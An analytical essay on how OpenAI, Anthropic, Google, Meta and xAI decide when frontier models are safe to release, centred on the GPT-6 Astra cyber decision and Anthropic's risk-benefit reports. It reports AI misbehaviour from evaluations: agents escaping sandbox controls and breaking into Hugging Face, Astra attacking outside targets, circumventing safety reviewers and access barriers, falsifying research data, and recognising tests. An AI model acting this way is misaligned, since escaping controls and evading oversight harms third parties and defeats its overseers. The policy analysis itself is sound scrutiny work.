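1. **Capabilities Report.** Staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether it has, and may ask for deeper testing.
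2. **Safeguards Report.** Staff list the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each one and how well they work. They also assess the residual risk.
3. **Recommendation.** The group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any residual risk, under the oversight of a board committee.

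By default, OpenAI does not release the model, so anyone who wants to release it bears the burden of proof. That protection depends on people who answer to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group.

For the first step, the group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, shows why the scores need interpreting. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that would point to High biological capability, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. This adjustment increased the number of biology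 tests Astra passed for the High level from two to three, out of four. OpenAI treated the model as having High biological capability.

Judgement mattered even more in cybersecurity, where the system card reports many scores but sets no threshold score for the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke into an official release of the browser after a total of about 41 hours of work, and gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack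 on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued against the Critical label by citing Irregular's result and saying that two targets are not "many", but it used its discretion cautiously and applied the label.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The framework also has a marginal-risk clause. Another developer might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, raising the danger to everyone whatever OpenAI does. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

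- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, presents the clause as a response to changes in what other developers release. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one model inconvenience honest users and protect few people.

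The third condition is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety", but OpenAI meets it by being even slightly better than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of serious attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61%. If every lab had the same clause, the least careful lab would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

That leaves only the first condition to limit the damage, and its effect depends on what "meaningfully" means. Ten releases that each raise the total risk by 1% might all pass, even though together they would raise it by about 10%.

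OpenAI's announcements about Astra contain no acknowledgement of this kind, so OpenAI probably did not use the clause. It could still have taken rivals' models into account, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much that influenced the result.

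### August 7 to September 3

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. Astra was not involved, but the break-in soon became linked to the Astra decision.

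On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

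"Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of proof, but it may be right under Kaplan's formula. If failing to recognise a Critical model is nine times as bad as delaying a safe one, OpenAI should act once the chance that the model is Critical reaches 10%.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. One of its new safeguards, monitoring a model's work, took extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the work itself used.

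OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

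OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and announced that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release, so outsiders could criticise the full evidence only after the decision. EPA, by contrast, had to publish its case on asbestos and take comments before it could ban anything.

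### Which text governed the release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governed the release. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". It does not appear to have done so. On August 18 it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework, and the system card used that version's definition of Critical. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework either, since OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach when it published the separate policy in May.

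Missing the update was not a clear breach, because OpenAI had written that it "expected" to make one. The framework is firmer about Critical cyber capability, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones.

OpenAI stopped the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls and let others continue. On a strict reading of its framework, all work should have stopped until a Critical standard existed. In OpenAI's favour, it had not yet rated the model Critical in August, and by the time it did, it had put new requirements in place and described them publicly. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether it had complied. An outsider can't settle whether it did, because the framework does not define what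 a Critical standard must contain or what counts as specifying one.

The gap remained after the release. On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which contains early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs. In it, the company wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

### The evidence OpenAI published

Most of the favourable evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The last row comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

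| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its training | 91.5% | 59% |
| Attacked off-limits systems planted in a very hard hacking test | 0% | About 56% |
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 0% | 5% |
| Tried to get around other warnings and access barriers | 19% | 64% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 tasks | 73 tasks |
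| Caused an unauthorised or harmful result in office work, with normal instructions | 3% | 8% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |

Some of these gaps overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI built the disguised requests to defeat earlier models, so it expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on them. But half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. The planted-systems test covered only two services, and OpenAI cautions that a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

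Attackers can also try again, which makes a 91.5% refusal rate less reassuring. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The refusal rate describes the model alone, though, and the released product has further filters. Four outside companies tested the model together with its safeguards and found no serious way around them. OpenAI itself did find new techniques for getting help with developing attacks, and added protections against them.

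The unfavourable evidence is substantial. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inserting malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute noted that Astra often suspected the setting was fake, so it may or may not behave better with real targets.

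Apollo had similar doubts about its own encouraging result. Depending on the settings, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated this in its release announcement, *Safety overview* (2026).

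A more basic problem with comparing Astra to its predecessor is that better behavior doesn't show that the remaining risk is small enough, which is the framework's test. If Astra takes harmful actions half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its greater skill makes each one three times as damaging, the total risk is one and a half times as large. OpenAI published a good deal about how often Astra misbehaves and how capable it is, but did not combine the two into an estimate of risk.

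Astra's risk also depends on who is using it. On tasks that involved writing a program to prove that a security flaw is exploitable, it completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations, much as the FDA can approve a drug for only some patients. This lets defenders find flaws before attackers do, but it makes the vetting one of the most important safeguards. The system card describes the vetting in general terms and gives no error rate.

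### What an outsider cannot check

The first missing piece is the residual risk, which every Safeguards Report should assess. OpenAI published only a summary of Astra's report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of weak points but a weaker one to withhold the conclusion, since an attacker would learn little from knowing that OpenAI put the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack at, say, 1 in 1,000. OpenAI may have no such number, and the public summary does not give even a rough level of risk.

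Outsiders also cannot tell how the reviewers interpreted "sufficiently." The summary lists the safeguards and states that they are sufficient, but it does not describe a slightly weaker set that would have failed. The Fifth Circuit could fault the asbestos ban because EPA had published costs and lives saved for each product. Critics of the Astra decision have many more test results to read but no comparable figures, so they cannot identify a step where the reasoning goes wrong.

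The public also cannot see any disagreement inside the company. The system card reports that the Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision, but it does not give the recommendation or mention whether anyone objected. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees, but not the public, can ask for a summary. The announcement could have read the same if the group had split four to three. Such a split would suggest that a slightly different group might have held the model back.

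Outside testers fill only part of this gap. They measured particular abilities and behaviours, but published no findings on whether the overall risk was low enough. Under the framework, OpenAI also decides whether a release needs outside testing. In its policy proposals, the company has asked for stronger oversight, with public institutions evaluating models before release and support for independent assessments.

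### Vague rule or necessary flexibility

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, appeared soon after the framework's second version in April 2025. It calls the standard for High models, that the risk be sufficiently minimized, "super vague" and points out that this would be the right answer at any level of danger, so it gives no guidance. The framework lists several kinds of argument for safety, such as that a model refuses harmful requests or that monitors catch misuse, but doesn't specify how strong the evidence for any of them must be.

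The critique finds the same problem in the capability thresholds. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives "novice" users meaningful help in creating a known threat, but this could mean one novice in 10,000 or all of them. The critique also predicts that OpenAI's leadership will do what it wants whether or not the Safety Advisory Group objects. The Astra decision neither confirms nor refutes that prediction. OpenAI delayed an important product and applied its most serious label, but nobody outside the company knows whether the group and the leadership ever disagreed.

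OpenAI defends flexibility by arguing that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. It calls the framework a "living document" and says its lists of safeguards are illustrations, not a checklist. It would like to write safety cases, which are structured arguments like those British nuclear operators prepare. But it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

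The Astra decision supports part of this argument. OpenAI had to retire both tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because its models had become too good for them. It wrote the planted-systems test only after the Hugging Face break-in. A framework with a list of tests fixed in April 2025 would have left out some of the most useful evidence.

This justifies leaving the choice of tests open, but not leaving the standard unstated. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, yet its inspectors have suggested factors to start from and must give reasons when they reject a company's case. OpenAI could likewise keep changing its tests while stating how sure the Safety Advisory Group must be and roughly how much residual risk it will accept. Its best reason for not doing so may be that nobody can yet estimate that risk well. If so, a published figure could give false comfort, as Judge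 Swygert expected Posner's formula to do.

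## Anthropic's finding that risks are justified by benefits

OpenAI's framework sets a standard for risk but names nothing to weigh against that risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar standard until February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around whether the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits".

### From fixed safeguards to a comparison

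Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards.

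Anthropic had already been loosening the levels. In October 2024, it stopped specifying its tests in advance and made its safeguard requirements less detailed. In May 2025, the month it first released models under the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters.

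Version 3, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, lists no later version.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Safeguards keep risks below acceptable levels | Benefits justify the risks |
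| Do benefits count? | No | Yes |
| Do rivals' safeguards count? | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Default outcome | Do not train or deploy | Not stated |

In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models "exceed their costs". That suggests a k of 1. The policy doesn't set a standard of proof for this comparison or a unit for measuring benefits or costs.

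### Whether one lab's caution makes the world safer

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the effect of one lab's caution depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

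Suppose two labs have 10 million users each. The careful lab's models create 1 unit of risk per million users and its rival's create 3, for a total of 40 units. If the careful lab pauses and all its users switch to the rival, the total rises to 60. If a quarter of them switch, it falls to 37.5. The pause increases the total risk only if more than a third of the users switch, and the policy contains no estimate of that share.

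A pause might also slow the rival down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the August report, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that rivals speed up because they train their models on Claude's answers, pick up Anthropic's research, attract more investment once Anthropic has shown what is possible, and push harder when they are behind. Anthropic's argument is incomplete if it counts the users a pause would send to rivals but not how much its own progress speeds them up.

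GovAI worries that other companies will treat the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's response to the collective action problem will have made it worse. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow in practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. That is a fair reading of the old text, but even a revisable promise has some force, because the company has to rewrite it in public before breaking it.

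Mowshowitz wants labs to honour a threshold even when they think a particular model shouldn't count, because labs in a hurry to release will find reasons to make exceptions. Some rules need correcting, so Mowshowitz would allow changes but demand much better reasons for a change made just before a model is due to cross the threshold.

Anthropic kept two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, which are those that could dramatically speed up AI research:

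- If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These standards of proof are high. If Anthropic thought there was a 60% chance that it was well ahead, it could reasonably say that it lacked clear evidence. Neither promise would then apply unless it had strong evidence about every relevant rival's safeguards. Under the old policy, doubt about a model's safeguards was a reason to hold it back. Now, doubt about competitors leaves Anthropic free to continue, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

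### Who decides, and when others must agree

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. Afterwards, they send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

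Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it concludes that the whole industry's models pose a high risk and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. In its report, it must compare rivals' models and safeguards with its own and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

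This is a stronger check than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which does not require a second body's approval. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major, and it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the procedure limits. Anthropic has probably not had to use the procedure yet, since both of its main reports this year rated the risks as low.

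The reports also follow a schedule separate from releases. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the analysis does not have to weigh them against benefits. The public may therefore use a model for months before Anthropic publishes a finding that its benefits justify its risks.

### Two sentences in February

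Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is just over 100 pages long, and its risk-benefit determination is two sentences. In the first, Anthropic says it believes the risks are low, with a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" about its effect on the speed of AI progress. In the second, it says its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The second sentence has a stray "while" and no main clause, but the summary at the front of the report has a complete version.

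The preceding four pages describe those beneficial things. Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of 70–75%. In the previous 28 days, more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching research literature. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that other labs can copy and advises lawmakers. It does not estimate how much good any of this does.

A short determination can be enough when it is obvious whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If the harm is 1 and the benefit is between 50 and 500 on the same scale, nobody needs to measure the benefit more precisely. Anthropic makes roughly this argument when it writes that the benefits section may become "more load-bearing if and when risks rise".

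The larger problem is that Anthropic weighed all its activities together, so its finding cannot show whether any single model does more harm than good. Suppose a company has three models, each with a harm of 10, and their benefits are 30, 30 and 5. The total benefit is 65 and the total harm is 30, so the company passes even with a k of 2. But the third model does more harm than good, and the company should withdraw it.

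Anthropic also chose an extreme alternative for comparison, arguing that if it were "no longer a frontier AI company", it would lose a rare opportunity to do good. It could instead have compared releasing a model now with releasing it three months later or only to vetted users. The Fifth Circuit faulted EPA's asbestos ban for a similar failure to consider intermediate options, and British safety inspectors avoid this problem by asking only about the next precaution.

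### Higher risks and the same conclusion in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to July 15. In the table below, misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developers or users would find clearly objectionable. The August ratings for research and weapons come from Mowshowitz's summary.

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models doing harm by themselves | Very low but not negligible | Low |
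| AI greatly speeding up research | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known kinds, low for novel ones | Low but not negligible |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but moved to "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" and points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these ratings.

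Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. The conclusion could easily be right, but a reader can't tell how close the result was. Suppose the benefit is 20 and must exceed k times the expected harm, which is 1 in February ("very low") and 5 in August ("low"). If k is 2, the work passes in both months. If k is 5, it passes in February but fails in August, when the benefit would have to exceed 25.

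The August report does set out the misalignment argument more carefully. Anthropic divides the risk into types, and breaks each into the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm. But Anthropic describes these quantities in words instead of numbers. It calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the resulting catastrophe. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance with 30% of the harm getting through, which is 0.3% of the full harm. Another might take it to mean 5% and 45%, which is 2.25%, more than seven times as much.

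Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In some of Anthropic's tests, models had internet access by mistake and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old tests after the events at OpenAI.

Another discovery led Anthropic in August to raise a February risk rating from "very low" to "low" in hindsight. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company failed to apply them to some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Mowshowitz puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and explains that their traffic was labeled "internal use". The February report did not account for this gap. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the mistake,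 but an outsider checking the February report could not have found it.

The August report also revealed Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than the released Mythos 5. Anthropic does not plan to release it. Mowshowitz suggests the reason may be that the model is too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to rivals. Those explanations would imply very different release thresholds.

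### From 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50

For novel biological weapons, Anthropic did use numbers. It estimated the chance that a well-resourced group, such as a state programme, would create and use a weapon much worse than COVID-19. Mowshowitz reports three steps:

1. Each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon.
2. Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success.
3. A successful attacker has a 5–20% chance per decade of using the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

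For one attacker, the low figures give 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000, and the high figures give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Anthropic's totals, which run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times as high. That would fit about ten attackers, but Mowshowitz does not give the number Anthropic used.

The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and the geometric midpoint is 1 in 1,000. The average is higher because a few bad possibilities contribute most of the expected harm. If each of the three estimates is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the average is about 1 in 260. A decision-maker comparing expected harm with benefit should use the average.

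Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean "upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars" in expected damage. It thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times worse. If the 1% chance means $100 billion in expected damage, the event itself would cost $10 trillion, and a weapon ten times worse would cost $100 trillion. The expected damage from such a weapon would then be between $500 million and $200 billion a year.

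Suppose that Anthropic's models bring benefits of $50 billion a year. If the models caused all of this risk, they would pass at the low end of the damage range even with a k of 99, and fail at the high end even with a k of 1. If they caused a tenth of it, the damage would be $50 million to $20 billion. They would then pass across the whole range with a k of 2, but fail at the high end with a k of 3. The finding therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how much of it comes from the models.

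Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. Mowshowitz also objects to treating 1 in 50 as the upper limit, because the method is so uncertain that the true figure could lie outside the range. But publishing the steps let a critic identify which numbers looked wrong, which would have been impossible if the risk had only been described as "low".

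### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" because Claude was far from able to do all of a researcher's work. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR noted that the section relied on a survey of 16 staff. Because colleagues tend to make the same errors, the average of 16 answers may be hardly more reliable than the average of four.

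METR later reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold for automated research.

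Under the policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. This happens if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be a major cause of a doubling in the speed of AI progress, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9 each year, doubling its speed means multiplying it by 81 each year.

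Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. The second revision took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. Under it, the threshold is not met if AI is speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has "proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is plausible, but the company was also redefining when outsiders must check its work.

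In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment "uncertain". Compulsory review depends on whether a report covers a highly capable model, so Anthropic could argue that review still isn't required, even though it has announced that the threshold is met. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

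Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. In a full review, the reviewer has 30 days to comment and may finish after Anthropic has made its decision. The reviewer must assess the report's reasoning and whether its redactions balance the company's interests against the public's interest in transparency. The policy doesn't specifically call for an opinion on the benefits, though a reviewer could dispute them as one of the report's "key claims".

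Giving an outside reviewer more access does not necessarily let the public see more. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers have an independent opinion but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

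### The pause on November 30

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) leads with Amodei's disclosure that training of the next model is also delayed. That delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

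The pause doesn't contradict the August finding, which covered Anthropic's activities up to July and not its next release, but nobody could have predicted the pause from it. For general releases, Anthropic has gone back to something close to its old rule of holding a model back until the safeguards are good enough. To check the decision to end the pause, an outsider would need to know how much better the filters must be. If they now let through 10 harmful answers per million requests, cutting that to either 9 or 1 would be an improvement.

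The pause is also hard to reconcile with the collective action argument, since users who want a new model can go to a competitor. Anthropic may believe that few will, or that other labs will follow its example. Amodei calls the second effect a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company attract staff and customers until rivals copy them. If other labs pause releases in the next few months, that will be some evidence for this effect.

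Amodei rejects the idea that the main question is whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, because developers can change the size of the risks. This is a good reason to compare ways of releasing a model. Suppose a new model would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4 each month. Two months' work on its filters would cut the monthly harm to 1, but the company will do that work only if it delays the release. Over a year, releasing immediately brings a benefit of 120 and a harm of 48, a net gain of 72. Waiting two months brings a benefit of 100 and a harm of 10, a net gain of 90. Both options pass with a k of 2, so a finding that the benefits justify the risks would allow either, even though waiting is better.

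## Proposals to state AI release thresholds as numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded this year that the risks of their models were low enough, but neither published a figure for how much risk would be too much. At least one other lab has published numerical limits, and several research groups have proposed ways to calculate them. Safety engineers call such a limit a risk acceptance criterion, a stated level of residual risk above which a company may not release its product.

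A number can fix three quite different things:

- **A test score.** The lab releases a model only if it answers fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous questions.
- **A level of capability.** The lab must add safeguards once a model can find, in a day, software flaws that take human experts a month.
- **A tolerated probability of harm.** The lab releases a model only if the chance that it will contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

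Some older industries state the risk they tolerate as a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American rule for aircraft, under which the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing must not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. AI labs mostly use levels of capability instead. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large labs, explains that capability is a less direct measure of risk but is easier to test. The lab must then show that a model below the capability threshold poses a small enough risk.

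### What the labs' own policies fix

The table quotes the operative words of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and two versions of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025 and 2026).

| Policy | Operative words | What they fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Safeguards bring residual risk "to an acceptable level" | Capability, in words |
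| Meta, version 2 | The model could "substantially contribute to any threat scenario" | Capability, in words |
| xAI, December 2025 | "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" | Test score |
| xAI, December 2025 | "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | Test score |
| xAI, June 2026 | "overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | No figure |

Google's policy defines the critical level for cyberattacks without giving a probability, although it could have included one. A model reaches that level if its help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm depends on probability. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The policy also includes an ordinary balancing test with a k of 1, which allows Google to depart from its recommended security for a model's weights if "the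 benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Meta requires safeguards when a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Suppose a model raises a small group's chance of making a known chemical weapon from 1% to 2%. One reviewer might call that substantial because the chance has doubled, while another might dismiss it as a rise of one percentage point. The safeguards must reduce the risk to that of a model that could not substantially contribute, so whether a model needs safeguards and whether they are good enough both depend on how reviewers interpret "substantially". American judges have the same difficulty with that word in Rule 403.

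Some capability levels contain numbers. One of Meta's cyber scenarios involves flaws that would take expert teams "one month or more, on average, to find". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold is 4 weeks. That is much easier to check than a word like "severe", though someone still has to decide what counts as a generation.

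### xAI's two limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its limits on test scores. It wrote a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. The other test, MASK, compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

This kind of limit is easy to apply, but its strictness depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model refuses every plainly worded request and answers a fifth of the cleverly disguised ones. If 20 of the 100 restricted questions are disguised, it answers four and passes. If 50 are disguised, it answers ten and fails. The company that has to pass the test also helped write it, and outsiders cannot see the mix because the test is internal.

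*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the MASK test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model could answer honestly nearly every time and still do great harm in the few cases that matter. The MASK limit of one in two is also very loose, since it permits a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time.

xAI dropped both numbers in the June 2026 version. Something similar had happened before. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July 2025. The final policy, published in August, left them out.

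The new text requires xAI to find the risks "acceptable" but does not define the word. Two of its sentences on residual risk appear word for word in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. Both sentences refer to the company's "risk tiers", which OpenAI sets out and xAI does not, so two labs can use identical wording without having the same threshold.

One clear benefit of publishing the numbers is that anyone can see they are gone. If Google's reviewers gradually loosened their interpretation of "acceptable", the wording of its policy would not show the change.

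### An outside assessment of twelve policies

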